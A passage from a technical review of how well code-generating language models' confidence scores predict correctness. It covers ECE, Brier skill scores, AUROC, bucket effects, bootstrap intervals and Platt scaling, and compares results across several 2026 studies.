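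Spiess and colleagues give two reference points for judging skill scores. The German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast, and the website FiveThirtyEight reported about 0.13 for its forecasts of World Cup football matches. By these standards, even small positive scores can be useful, and the 0.29 in the example would be excellent.

In real data, ECE can also change while AUROC stays the same. Platt scaling lowered the ECE of GPT-3.5's self-judged probability on HumanEval from 0.37 to 0.11 but left its AUROC at 0.73. The scaling changed the probabilities without changing how well they ranked the programs. Across their experiments, Spiess and colleagues found little relationship between AUROC and ECE after scaling, but a strong one between AUROC and the skill score.

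### How a low ECE can mislead

Recalibration can produce nearly constant scores in practice, like the 0.70 in the example. If a raw score has almost no relationship to correctness, recalibration will map nearly every program to the overall pass rate, since that is the best available guess. All the programs then fall into one bucket, which Spiess and colleagues call bucket collapse. ECE is close to zero because the score matches the pass rate in that bucket, but the score doesn't distinguish programs that are more likely to be correct from the rest. To avoid giving a false impression, Spiess and colleagues leave out the ECE of any recalibrated score with a skill score below 0.05.

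The skill score exposes bucket collapse, but it doesn't show what a confidence score is based on. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Calibration Is Not Enough* by simulating 100,000 questions with ten answers each. They gave each question a difficulty d, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and made each answer correct with probability 1 − d. They then tested a confidence score of 1 − d, which depends only on the question's difficulty, so all ten answers to a question have the same score.

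The difficulty-only estimator had an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. A constant score of 0.5 had an ECE of 0, a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.50. The estimator's skill score is therefore about a third, which would be an outstanding result for code. Its AUROC is high because most pairs compare answers to different questions, and correct answers come mostly from easy questions.

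Such an estimator can be useful for some purposes, although Xia and colleagues call it uninformative in practice. A developer who has one program per task could use an accurate estimate of difficulty to decide which tasks need careful review. The estimator would not help someone choose between two programs for the same task or find out whether a particular program contains a mistake.

Some evidence suggests that difficulty contributes to the results for code models. Rathnasuriya and Yang computed six scores from the prompt alone. For CodeLlama on HumanEval+, one of these had an AUROC of 0.70, higher than any of the 17 scores they computed from generated programs. For the other three models on that benchmark, the prompt-based scores reached only 0.56 to 0.59, and the best program-based scores did better.

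To separate the two effects, a researcher can sample several programs for each problem, instead of using greedy decoding, and calculate AUROC only from pairs of one passing and one failing program for the same problem. The estimator in the simulation would then have an AUROC of 0.5. Problems where every program passes or every program fails contribute no pairs, so this method requires a benchmark of intermediate difficulty. When benchmarks are pooled and one is much easier than another, a score can have a high AUROC merely by being higher on the easy one.

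None of these measures can detect that a confidence score was computed from the labels it is evaluated against. Siddiq and colleagues tested one such score, which gave all 20 programs for a task the same confidence, equal to the share of them that passed the security check. Its ECE was 0.00 at every temperature. For GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero, its Brier score was 0.01, which corresponds to a skill score of about 0.9. They point out that this score can't distinguish between programs for the same task. A more basic problem is that the security check results also serve as the labels, so good calibration was guaranteed, and anyone able to compute the score could simply look at the results.

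An average over all programs can also hide calibration errors where they do the most damage. In *Beyond Confidence*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) studied seven models that look for defects and security holes in existing code. They argue that ECE gives low-confidence predictions, which users would disregard, as much weight as the high-confidence predictions users would act on. In their experiments, recalibration often improved the calibration measures without improving decisions about which predictions to accept. These models classified code instead of writing it, but the objection applies to any use of ECE.

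It helps to state what would happen at a realistic threshold. Suppose the developer in the worked example accepts every program with a score of at least 0.8. With scores of 0.9 and 0.4, the developer accepts 60 programs, and 90% of them are correct. With scores of 0.99 and 0.90, or a constant 0.95, the developer accepts all 100, and 70% are correct. With a constant 0.70, the developer accepts none, so the rate of False Trust (the share of all programs that are wrong but score above the threshold) is zero even though the score was no use. The share of programs accepted therefore needs to appear beside the error rate.

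### Buckets, bias and sample size

ECE depends on how the buckets are drawn. In another example set of 100 programs, 50 score 0.66 and 45 of them pass, while the other 50 score 0.74 and 25 of them pass. With five buckets of equal width, all the programs fall between 0.6 and 0.8. The mean score and the pass rate are both 0.70, so ECE is 0. With ten buckets, the two groups are separate and each has a gap of 0.24, so ECE is 0.24. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) describes the general effect, in which opposite errors within a bucket can cancel out. In this example, incorrect programs also tend to score higher than correct ones, giving an AUROC of 0.26.

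Token-probability scores are especially likely to fall in the same bucket because they vary so little. On HumanEval+, CodeLlama's mean token probabilities averaged about 0.96, with a standard deviation of only 0.01. With ten equal-width buckets, nearly every program is in the top one. ECE then reduces to the difference between the average score and the pass rate, 0.96 − 0.34 = 0.62, and doesn't show whether programs scored 0.97 pass more often than those scored 0.94. Buckets with equal numbers of programs would show this.

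Using more buckets can make a calibration estimate less reliable, because each bucket holds fewer cases and chance has a larger effect. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) distinguish two biases in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Grouping different scores together makes ECE too low, while estimating pass rates from a limited number of cases makes it too high. They compared image classifiers on about 40,000 images using 15, 100 and 5,000 buckets. The more accurate models appeared better or worse calibrated depending on the number of buckets. With 5,000 buckets, each held only about eight images, and much of the measured error was due to chance.

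The upward bias in ECE can be large for code benchmarks. With one program for each of HumanEval's 164 problems, ten equally filled buckets hold about 16 programs each. A perfectly calibrated score spread evenly between 0 and 1 would still have an average ECE of about 0.08 by chance. With MBPP's 974 problems, the average would be about 0.03. Spiess and colleagues report ECEs between 0.07 and 0.11 after Platt scaling for the HumanEval scores that had useful skill, and some of that error is probably noise.

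The bias also depends on the pass rate and is greatest near 50%. In a bucket of 16 programs, the average gap due to chance is about 0.06 if the true pass rate is 90%, and about 0.10 if it is 60%. If a change makes the programs worse and the scores fall to match, the measured ECE could therefore rise even though calibration is no worse. This is a particular risk when comparing prompts.

*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that the bias of a squared version of ECE becomes negligible only when there are few buckets relative to the number of cases. For 164 programs, five buckets of about 33 programs are more sensible than ten smaller ones, although chance would still add about 0.05 to the measured ECE. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses a method called ECESweep, which keeps increasing the number of buckets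 as long as accuracy rises from each bucket to the next. Researchers then don't have to choose the number themselves, but the method can't compensate for having too little data. A simple check is to repeat the calculation with a different number of buckets and see whether the conclusion holds.

Small samples affect the other measures too. A 70% pass rate on HumanEval has a 95% interval of about 7 percentage points either way. The uncertainty in AUROC depends largely on the size of the smaller group, whether that is the passing or the failing programs. OpenCoder failed only 36 of the 164 problems in HumanEval+, and by a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.65 measured on all 164 programs would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.75. Rathnasuriya and Yang's 17 scores for that model ranged from 0.50 to 0.64, so most of the differences between the scores could be due to chance. They left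 BigCodeBench out of this comparison because several models produced too few passing programs.

Researchers usually compute confidence intervals with the bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from the original data, with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. They recalculate the measure on a few thousand such samples and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. When the data include several programs per problem, they should draw whole problems, each with all its programs. Programs for the same problem tend to pass or fail together, so treating them as independent makes the results look more precise than they are.

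Confidence intervals can be much too narrow when they treat programs written for the same task as independent. Siddiq and colleagues report an ECE of 0.463 for GPT-4o-mini's verbalized confidence, with a 95% interval of 0.446 to 0.482. That is about the width expected from 2,000 independent programs, but the 2,000 programs at each temperature came from only 100 tasks, with 20 programs each. The very low Brier score of their consistency measure implies that programs for the same task nearly always had the same outcome at temperature zero. In that case, the 2,000 programs carry about as much information as 110 independent ones, and the interval should be roughly four times as wide. The gap between GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash, whose ECE was 0.254, would probably remain after this correction, but the smaller gap to Qwen3-Coder-Next, at 0.414, might not.

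Comparisons should use paired resampling. When Rathnasuriya and Yang compared models on MBPP+ before and after instruction tuning, they drew the same problems for both versions in each resample and calculated the difference in AUROC. For DeepSeek-Coder the difference was 0.126, with an interval of 0.045 to 0.209, so the improvement was probably real. For OpenCoder it was −0.014, with an interval of −0.091 to 0.065, so AUROC may have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

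These intervals show roughly how many problems a study needs. With 378 problems, the difference in AUROC was uncertain by about 0.08 either way. An interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of problems, so halving this uncertainty to 0.04 would take about 1,500 problems. HumanEval alone is too small to detect modest differences. Generating more programs for each of its problems improves the estimate for those problems and allows comparisons within a problem, but it adds little information about how well a score would perform on new problems.

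### What to report

A calibration result for a code model should include at least the following:

- The correctness label, including the version of the test suite, the time limit, the handling of flaky tests and the number of problems left out.
- The number of problems, the number of programs per problem, and how many programs passed and failed.
- The pass rate and the average score, since their difference shows whether the score is too high or too low overall.
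- ECE, with the number and type of buckets, and a reliability diagram that shows how many programs each bucket holds.
- The Brier score and the skill score.
- AUROC, calculated within problems as well if there are several programs for each.
- The share of programs above a realistic threshold, and the pass rate among them.
- A 95% interval for each measure, from resampling whole problems, and a paired interval for every comparison.

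## How well confidence matches correctness when prompts are left unchanged

Published evaluations of code models report different subsets of these measures. They consistently find that token-probability scores, taken at face value, are a poor estimate of the chance that a program passes its tests. Results vary more on how well the scores separate working programs from broken ones.

### Three older models on three tasks

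Spiess and colleagues ran the first broad study, testing OpenAI's Codex and GPT-3.5 and a smaller model, CodeGen2. The models completed single lines in real Python projects, wrote the short functions in HumanEval and MBPP, and fixed one-line bugs from Defects4J (120 bugs) and SStubs (3,000). SStubs has no tests, so a fix there counted as correct only if it matched the known fix exactly.

Across these five datasets, the ECE of mean token probability and sequence probability ranged from 0.09 to 0.73. The best skill score among the 26 combinations of model, dataset and confidence measure was 0.00. A developer who ignored the confidence measures and assumed the overall pass rate for every program would have done at least as well in every case.

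When the models wrote whole functions, the two scores failed in opposite directions.

| Model and benchmark | Pass rate | ECE of mean token probability | ECE of sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen2, HumanEval | 23% | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| CodeGen2, MBPP | 29% | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Codex, HumanEval | 47% | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Codex, MBPP | 62% | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| GPT-3.5, HumanEval | 65% | 0.23 | 0.63 |
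| GPT-3.5, MBPP | 72% | 0.14 | 0.71 |

Mean token probability was too high because most tokens in any fluent program are easy to predict, whether or not the program works. If the scores were too high throughout, each row's average score equals its pass rate plus its ECE, which puts all six averages between 0.81 and 0.90. The two highest averages belong to CodeGen2, the weakest model. The score hardly reflects a model's ability, so the ECE depends mostly on how often the model fails.

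Sequence probability was too low because it is the product of the token probabilities, which shrinks with every token. In every row, its ECE is within about 0.02 of the pass rate, as it would be if every program scored near zero. CodeGen2 looks much better calibrated than GPT-3.5 by this measure only because its programs usually fail, so scores near zero are closer to its pass rate.

Single lines are short enough that the product of their token probabilities doesn't collapse toward zero. On line completions, the ECE of sequence probability was 0.15 or 0.16 for all three models, and its skill score was just below zero. Mean token probability was still far too high, with an ECE of 0.46 to 0.50. Only 52% of completions with a mean token probability above 90% passed their tests.

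Mean token probability was worst calibrated on bug fixing, with an ECE of 0.62 to 0.73. The prompt contains the buggy line, and a fix usually repeats most of it, so nearly all the tokens are easy to predict. CodeGen2 often repeated the buggy line unchanged and fixed so few bugs that Spiess and colleagues left its results out of this comparison.

A badly calibrated score can still rank programs fairly well. GPT-3.5's sequence probability on HumanEval had an AUROC of 0.77, the highest for any token-probability score in the study, despite its ECE of 0.63. Its mean token probability had an AUROC of 0.61 on the same programs. For Codex, sequence probability and mean token probability had about the same AUROC (0.70 and 0.71). For CodeGen2, mean token probability had a much higher AUROC than sequence probability (0.67 against 0.44), but CodeGen2 solved only 38 of the 164 problems, so its figures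 are especially uncertain. On line completions, both scores had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.68 for every model.

When GPT-3.5 was asked whether its own HumanEval programs were correct, its normalised probabilities had a skill score of 0.01. This rose to 0.19 when the prompt also included five earlier programs for similar problems, each labelled as correct or incorrect. On line completions, adding five similar examples raised the score from −0.15 to 0.08, while adding five randomly chosen ones lowered it to −0.29. The scores with similar examples are the best uncorrected results in the study, but this method needs a store of programs with known test results.

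### Four open models with stronger tests

Rathnasuriya and Yang repeated this kind of measurement in 2026 on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and OpenCoder. They compared 17 scores on HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Some scores came from the token probabilities of one program, some from the differences among up to ten sampled programs, and two from a language model acting as a judge.

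The best AUROC for each pair of model and benchmark was between 0.598 and 0.696. This range somewhat overstates how well any single score would do, because the best of 17 scores was picked for each pair after the results were known, and it differed from one pair to another. The geometric mean of the token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.67 on HumanEval+ and 0.52 to 0.62 on MBPP+. The score listed as sequence probability has exactly the same AUROC as perplexity in all eight pairs, so it was presumably also corrected for length. If so, the study doesn't test the uncorrected product of token probabilities, which ranked GPT-3.5's programs so well.

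The AUROC is low mainly because passing and failing programs have nearly the same scores. Rathnasuriya and Yang averaged the mean token probabilities of passing and failing programs separately for each model on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench. Of these 24 averages, 22 were above 0.9 and the lowest was 0.88. On HumanEval+ and MBPP+, passing programs had the higher average for every model, but by no more than 0.02.

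Some of these differences are statistically significant but too small to be of much use. On HumanEval+, CodeLlama's confidence averaged 0.962 for passing programs and 0.956 for failing ones (p = 0.002). The standard deviation within each group was about twice that difference, so the two groups overlap heavily and no threshold could separate them well.

Uncorrected mean token probability also had a negative skill score in every case, from −0.21 to −0.85 on MBPP+ and from −2.7 to −12.9 on BigCodeBench. The average of the least likely 10% of tokens scored much better on MBPP+, between −0.15 and −0.02, largely because it happened to be close to the pass rate. CodeLlama's bottom-10% averages were around 0.53, for example, and 46% of its programs passed. On BigCodeBench, its averages were higher but its programs passed far less often, so its skill score was −7.9.

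### Accepting only the most confident programs

A developer may not need calibrated probabilities if the highest-scoring programs are reliably better. To test whether they are, Rathnasuriya and Yang ranked each model's programs by mean token probability and accepted only the top 10%, 25% and so on.

On MBPP+, selecting the programs with the highest confidence raised the pass rate for some models. CodeLlama's pass rate rose from 46.0% for all programs to 65.8% for the top 10%, and Qwen2.5-Coder's rose from 65.9% to 80.0% for the top 25%. DeepSeek-Coder's rose very little. OpenCoder had the highest pass rate for all programs, but its rate fell from 71.2% to 67.4% for the top 25%.

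These groups are small, since the top 10% of 378 programs is only 38. For CodeLlama, 25 of the 38 passed, so the 95% interval for its pass rate in this group runs from roughly 51% to 81%. An improvement is likely, but its size is uncertain. A developer who accepted only these programs would also have to review or discard the other 340.

On BigCodeBench, DeepSeek-Coder and OpenCoder improved modestly, while CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder got worse. None of CodeLlama's 285 highest-scoring programs passed, and neither did any of Qwen2.5-Coder's top 114. Chance can't explain this, because we would expect about 19 of CodeLlama's top 285 to pass if scores were unrelated to correctness.

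Rathnasuriya and Yang also prompted the models to write code only if they were more than 95% confident and otherwise to reply "I don't know", with a penalty for mistakes. In the example they show, the task was to check whether a number is the difference of two squares. OpenCoder still wrote a program, but it checked for a sum of two squares. They report the same tendency in the other models but give no rate.

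### What instruction tuning changed

Instruction tuning raised the mean token probability of OpenCoder's failing programs from 0.87 to 0.92 and roughly halved their average entropy on MBPP+, from 0.475 to 0.240. Passing programs changed by a similar amount, so the confidence score remained almost useless for telling passing programs from failing ones, with an AUROC of 0.52 before tuning and 0.51 after.

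After tuning, DeepSeek-Coder also had higher confidence in its failing programs, but its scores ranked programs better. Its AUROC rose from 0.44, where failing programs tended to score higher than passing ones, to 0.57. A rise in confidence therefore doesn't show whether a score has become more or less informative. It also doesn't show whether calibration got worse, because that depends on how much tuning raised the pass rate as well.

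### Why two models scored higher on their failures

Rathnasuriya and Yang interpret the BigCodeBench results for CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder as a systematic mismatch in which the models are most confident when they are wrong. The table gives the average scores on BigCodeBench, with standard deviations in brackets for the bottom-10% average.

| Model | Pass rate | Mean token probability: passing, failing | Bottom-10% average: passing, failing |
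|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 6.5% | 0.943, 0.956 | 0.60 (0.09), 0.73 (0.20) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 8.2% | 0.897, 0.920 | 0.46 (0.12), 0.57 (0.22) |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 20.6% | 0.913, 0.909 | 0.51 (0.08), 0.50 (0.08) |
| OpenCoder | 23.8% | 0.936, 0.934 | 0.58 (0.10), 0.58 (0.10) |

One reason to suspect a technical fault is the pass rate of Qwen2.5-Coder, the 7-billion-parameter model, on BigCodeBench. It solved 8.2% of the tasks, less than half as many as DeepSeek-Coder, although the two models were level on HumanEval+ (71% and 70%) and MBPP+ (66% for both). *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family as Qwen2.5-Coder solved 29.7% of a 155-task selection from BigCodeBench. The selection and the prompts may explain some of the difference, but the larger model would hardly be expected to score so much lower.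 There is no similar comparison for CodeLlama, an older and weaker model for which a low pass rate is less surprising.

The spread of the scores also differs between models. For DeepSeek-Coder and OpenCoder, scores vary about equally among passing and failing programs. For the two reversed models, the bottom-10% averages vary about twice as much among failing programs as among passing ones, and the mean for failing programs is well above the median. This suggests that the failures include both ordinary wrong programs and a group of outputs with extremely high scores.

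A rough calculation supports this for CodeLlama. Suppose that a third of its failures had a bottom-10% average close to 1, and that the rest resembled its passing programs, with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.09. All the failures together would then have a mean of 0.73, a median of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.20, compared with reported values of 0.73, 0.67 and 0.20. About 355 failures would be near-certain, which would also explain why none of the top 285 programs passed. For Qwen2.5-Coder, assuming that about a fifth of the failures were near-certain gives a less exact match.

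If even the least likely tokens in an output are nearly certain, the output is unlikely to be a normal attempt at a hard task. A model would produce such an output if it repeated the same line until it reached the output limit, or if it copied the prompt. Rathnasuriya and Yang list truncation and the choice of which tokens to count among the details that may have affected their scores.

Formatting or truncation could therefore explain the reversal, but nobody has shown that it does. Without the near-certain outputs, both models' pass rates would still be only about 10%, so if a fault of this kind caused the low pass rates, it must also have affected programs with ordinary scores. Counting the failures that reached the output limit or didn't parse as Python would do much to settle the question.

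Until then, the results from the other two models are a better guide to BigCodeBench. Their passing and failing programs had almost identical scores, so the scores do little to tell the two apart, but they are not reversed.

### Better results from entropy and from running code

*Code Is More Than Text* reports more favourable results for five open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. The benchmarks were HumanEval, MBPP and two sets of 1,000 problems from APPS, a collection of competitive programming tasks. An ensemble of three signals achieved an average AUROC of 0.776, compared with 0.696 for the strongest methods borrowed from work on ordinary text.

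The first signal is top-5 entropy, the average entropy at the five most uncertain positions in the program. The second is how closely ten plans agree when the model writes them in plain English. The third is the share of ten tests written by the model that its program passes. The official tests that determine correctness stay hidden.

Most of the improvement comes from running the tests. On their own, the self-written tests averaged an AUROC of 0.752 across the five models, compared with 0.655 for top-5 entropy. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on MBPP, removing the tests lowered AUROC from 0.748 to 0.617, while removing the entropy lowered it only to 0.746. The 0.776 is therefore good evidence for executing code but little evidence about token probabilities.

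The baseline of 0.696 comes from sampling ten programs and comparing them with whichever similarity measure worked best for each model. It doesn't use token probabilities either. Mean token probability scored only 0.56 on average.

For scores based on one program, the most important result is that top-5 entropy beat mean token probability for all five models, with average gains of 0.07 to 0.12. It also did better for Qwen3-Coder-30B in C++, Java, Go and JavaScript, where its AUROC was 0.63 to 0.69, compared with 0.50 to 0.59 for mean token probability. With Qwen3-14B, top-5 entropy took 2.3 seconds per HumanEval problem, while comparing sampled programs took 7.1 seconds.

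The gain depends on the benchmark. Averaged over the five models, top-5 entropy had an AUROC of about 0.71 and 0.69 on the two APPS sets, but only 0.63 on HumanEval and 0.60 on MBPP. The last two figures are close to those Rathnasuriya and Yang found for their scores. The HumanEval figures are also noisy because strong models fail few of its problems, with Qwen3-Coder-30B failing only nine.

The paper reports neither ECE nor Brier scores. The ensemble converts the signals to ranks before combining them, so a combined value of 0.8 is not meant as an 80% chance of being correct.

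### Why the headline figures differ

The studies' results are closer when they use similar scores on the same benchmarks. The table shows the range of AUROC across models for simple averages of token probabilities. The middle row uses the geometric mean and the stronger tests of HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and the other two rows use the arithmetic mean.

| Models | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-3.5 and CodeGen2 | 0.61–0.71 | 0.52–0.69 |
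| Four open models, 7–8 billion parameters | 0.62–0.67 | 0.52–0.62 |
| Five open models, 14–32 billion parameters | 0.39–0.68 | 0.51–0.60 |

For these twelve models, averaged token probabilities usually distinguished correct programs from incorrect ones somewhat better than chance, but their AUROC exceeded 0.70 only once. The headline figures differ mostly because they measure different things. The ECE of 0.73 is for a raw average of token probabilities on bug fixes, the AUROC of 0.696 is for the best of 17 scores on short functions, and the AUROC of 0.776 is for an ensemble that runs its own tests.

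The mix of problems in a benchmark also affects how well a score predicts correctness. When Rathnasuriya and Yang sampled 50 programs for each MBPP+ task, a model either reliably solved or never solved most of the tasks. A score can therefore predict correctness across a benchmark largely by identifying the tasks that are too hard for the model. This is easier when tasks vary widely in difficulty, which may partly explain why top-5 entropy did better on APPS. None of these studies compared passing and failing programs for the same task, so they can't show how much the scores would help a developer choose between two attempts.

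### A comparison that used the tests as a score

Rakasi and colleagues compared five methods on HumanEval, using three small models of 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. They measured the correlation between each method's score and whether the program passed. For average token entropy, the correlations were −0.42, −0.23 and −0.22. These are negative, as expected, since more entropy should mean more failures, but they are weak. Verbalized confidence did worse for every model.

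One method, called P(True), appears to do far better, with correlations of 0.84, 0.78 and 0.30. Here the name means the share of several sampled programs that pass the benchmark's tests, though it usually means the model's own estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. Like the consistency score of Siddiq and colleagues, this share uses the same tests that decide correctness, so it can't serve as a confidence score.

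In another experiment, a small classifier read the model's internal activations and triggered a new attempt when it predicted high uncertainty. On HumanEval, this lowered the pass rate of all three models by 3 to 10 percentage points, but the test had only 31 problems, so 3 points is a single problem. On the 155 BigCodeBench tasks, two models lost 3 to 4 points and one gained 6. These results give no reason to expect a benefit, but they are too noisy to establish harm.

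Retrying until the program passed the tests raised the pass rate every time, by 6 to 26 percentage points. An increase was almost guaranteed, because the same tests were used to determine when to stop and whether the final program was correct.

### Confidence in the security of code

The largest calibration error for token probabilities comes from the security study by Siddiq and colleagues. The expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.79 and 0.81 for both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash at every sampling temperature. Only 12% to 17% of the programs both worked and resisted attack.

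The confidence scores were almost useless for identifying insecure programs. At temperature zero, 83.5% of Gemini's programs failed the security standard, and all of those scored at least 0.8. For GPT-4o-mini, 85.5% of programs failed, and 85.0% of all programs both failed and scored at least 0.8. A team that reviewed only code scoring below 0.8 would have accepted almost all the programs without review.

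Verbalized confidence had a lower ECE, but its ECE also depends heavily on the pass rate. When Siddiq and colleagues kept only GPT-4o-mini's working programs, the ECE of its verbalized confidence fell from 0.46 to 0.29. The confidence figures for those programs had not changed, but about 39% of those programs were secure, compared with 14% of all programs.

The same researchers then asked the models to fix known vulnerabilities in real C, Java, PHP or Python projects. The ECE of verbalized confidence rose from 0.41 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.16 to 0.72 for Gemini. The researchers attribute the rise to the complexity of whole projects and to patches that didn't build. However, the task also changed from writing new code to repairing old code, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of project size. They did not measure token probabilities here, so it is unknown whether the calibration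 of those would worsen similarly.

### Larger and newer models

Evidence on larger models is sparse, partly because the providers of the strongest ones often withhold token probabilities. In *CODE-MUE*, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason to avoid using them. They instead sample several programs, run them on the same inputs and measure how much the results differ. Across eight models, this kind of score reached an AUROC above 0.85 on several benchmarks.

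Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) provide the best available comparison across model sizes in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*. They tested seven open models on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming contest problems. For each problem, they generated 12 programs, averaged the share of hidden tests the programs passed, and correlated that average with token-level entropy.

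The correlation was between −0.11 and 0.27 for the five models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. It was positive for three of them, so their confidence was slightly higher on the problems they did worse on. The correlation was −0.42 and −0.43 for the two largest models, Qwen3-Coder-485B and gpt-oss-120B.

This may mean that token probabilities become more informative as models grow, but two models are not enough to establish a trend. The largest positive value, 0.27 for Qwen3-14B, is doubtful because it would take about 3,000 problems to produce the reported p-value of 3 × 10⁻⁵³, while another model's p-value implies about 500. The correlation also uses averages for whole problems, so it measures whether a model is less certain on hard problems, not whether it is less certain about its wrong programs.

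Grouping the 12 programs by their behaviour worked better for every model, with correlations of −0.60 to −0.74, but it fails when a model keeps making the same mistake. Wei and colleagues looked at easy problems for which at least three of six sampled programs were wrong. Five or six of the programs had the same incorrect behaviour in 49% of these cases for Qwen3-8B and 31% for GLM4-9B.

None of these studies tested how well token probabilities are calibrated on the leading models of 2026. Such a test would need hard problems, because a strong model could appear well calibrated on an easy benchmark even if its scores contained no information about which programs fail. For example, mean token probability is typically about 0.95, and Qwen3-Coder-30B solves about 95% of HumanEval, so giving every program a score of 0.95 would produce an ECE close to zero.

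## Correcting scores after the fact

Token-probability scores are wrong in a fairly regular way. A developer who has some programs with known test results can therefore learn how raw scores relate to pass rates and correct new scores to match. This correction doesn't change the model and takes almost no computing time. In most published tests it greatly lowers ECE, but it does little to help a developer tell working programs from broken ones.

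### Platt scaling step by step

The usual method is Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999 for a different kind of classifier. The first step is to collect programs from the model, run their tests, and record each program's raw score c and its label y (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect). The second is to take the logarithm of each score. The third is to fit a logistic curve,

corrected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a ln c + b))),

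where the slope a sets how strongly the corrected score responds to the raw one and the intercept b shifts all the scores up or down. Fitting means choosing the a and b that minimise the total of −ln(corrected score) over the correct programs and −ln(1 − corrected score) over the incorrect ones.

In the earlier worked example, 60 of the 100 programs scored 0.99 and 90% of them passed, while the other 40 scored 0.90 and 40% of them passed. The best fit to these results is a ≈ 27.3 and b ≈ 2.47. The fitted curve corrects 0.99 to 0.90 and 0.90 to 0.40, and would correct a new program's raw score of 0.95 to 0.74. On these 100 programs, the correction lowers ECE from 0.25 to 0 and raises the skill score from −0.21 to 0.29.

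Those figures are too optimistic because the curve was tested on the programs used to fit it. The last step is to test the curve on other programs. Spiess and colleagues split their data into five parts, fitted the curve on four, applied it to the fifth, and repeated this until every program had a corrected score. If the data include several programs per problem, all the programs for a given problem should go in the same part, so that the curve isn't tested on problems used to fit it.

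### Simpler and more flexible curves

Temperature scaling has only one parameter, T, and replaces a score c with

1 / (1 + e^(−L/T)), where L = ln(c / (1 − c)).

Temperature scaling is the same operation as changing the sampling temperature, but it is applied to the finished score, with T chosen to fit the labels. A T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5. Because T is the only parameter to fit, the method rarely overfits, but it can't move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other. CodeLlama's mean token probability on BigCodeBench averaged about 0.95 and its pass rate was 6.5%, so the best temperature scaling could do was give every program a score of about 0.5. Platt scaling can push those scores below 0.5 because it also has an intercept.

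Isotonic regression assumes only that the corrected score never falls as the raw score rises. It sorts the programs by raw score and merges neighbouring groups wherever the higher-scoring group has the lower pass rate. Suppose five programs, ordered from lowest to highest score, fail, pass, fail, pass and pass. The second and third are in the wrong order, so the method merges them, and the corrected scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The top two programs get a score of 1 based on only two passes, which shows how the method overfits when data are scarce. Histogram binning, which replaces each score with the pass rate of its bucket, has the same weakness when buckets hold few programs. Spiess and colleagues avoided both methods because their function benchmarks had only a few hundred problems.

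Rathnasuriya and Yang applied Platt scaling and isotonic regression to two confidence scores and two entropy scores, for four models on two benchmarks. Of the 32 skill scores for each method, 21 were negative after isotonic regression and 3 after Platt scaling, not counting those that round to zero. Most were only slightly negative. Isotonic regression also produced the highest skill score in the comparison, 0.041, so its more flexible curve sometimes helps.

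### Why the ranking stays the same

Rescaling scores with a curve that always rises keeps the programs in the same order, and AUROC depends only on that order. Platt scaling with a positive slope therefore can't change AUROC. A negative slope reverses the order, so an AUROC of 0.4 becomes 0.6. Isotonic regression can create ties, which may shift AUROC a little, but it never puts a lower-scoring program above a higher-scoring one.

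This also limits the skill score. In the three-part formula for the Brier score, a rising curve can reduce the miscalibration M to zero, but it can't change the separation term S. The best possible skill score after correction is therefore S / (r(1 − r)), where r is the overall pass rate. If passing and failing programs have nearly the same raw scores, S is close to zero, so correction can't raise the skill score much above zero.

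### How much correction helps

Platt scaling lowered the average ECE from 0.32 to 0.03 across all the models, tasks and scores that Spiess and colleagues tested. Much of that drop comes from bucket collapse. Better evidence that correction works comes from the scores that still had a skill score of at least 0.05 after correction. Their average ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

| Score and benchmark | AUROC | Skill before | Skill after |
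|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, sequence probability, HumanEval | 0.77 | −1.70 | 0.15 |
| Codex, mean token probability, HumanEval | 0.71 | −0.38 | 0.14 |
| Codex, mean token probability, MBPP | 0.69 | −0.03 | 0.12 |
| GPT-3.5, sequence probability, MBPP | 0.70 | −2.50 | 0.07 |
| GPT-3.5, mean token probability, line completion | 0.68 | −0.87 | 0.08 |
| GPT-3.5, mean token probability, HumanEval | 0.61 | −0.18 | −0.02 |
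| GPT-3.5, mean token probability, MBPP | 0.56 | −0.09 | 0.00 |

A skill score before correction poorly predicts the skill score after it. On HumanEval, GPT-3.5's sequence probability had a far lower skill score than its mean token probability before correction. After correction, it had the highest skill score of any token-probability score when correctness was judged by tests, because it ranked the programs better. AUROC is therefore a better basis than raw ECE for choosing which score to correct.

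Correction hardly helped with program repair, where the best skill score for token probabilities was 0.05, for Codex on SStubs. CodeGen2's skill scores after correction were also close to zero on whole functions, although they reached 0.07 and 0.08 on single lines.

Rathnasuriya and Yang's results are less encouraging. For CodeLlama's mean token probability on BigCodeBench, Platt scaling lowered the Brier score from 0.856 to 0.061, but the skill score was only about 0.001. For the other three models, Brier scores fell from 0.66–0.78 to 0.08–0.18, with skill scores of 0.003 or less.

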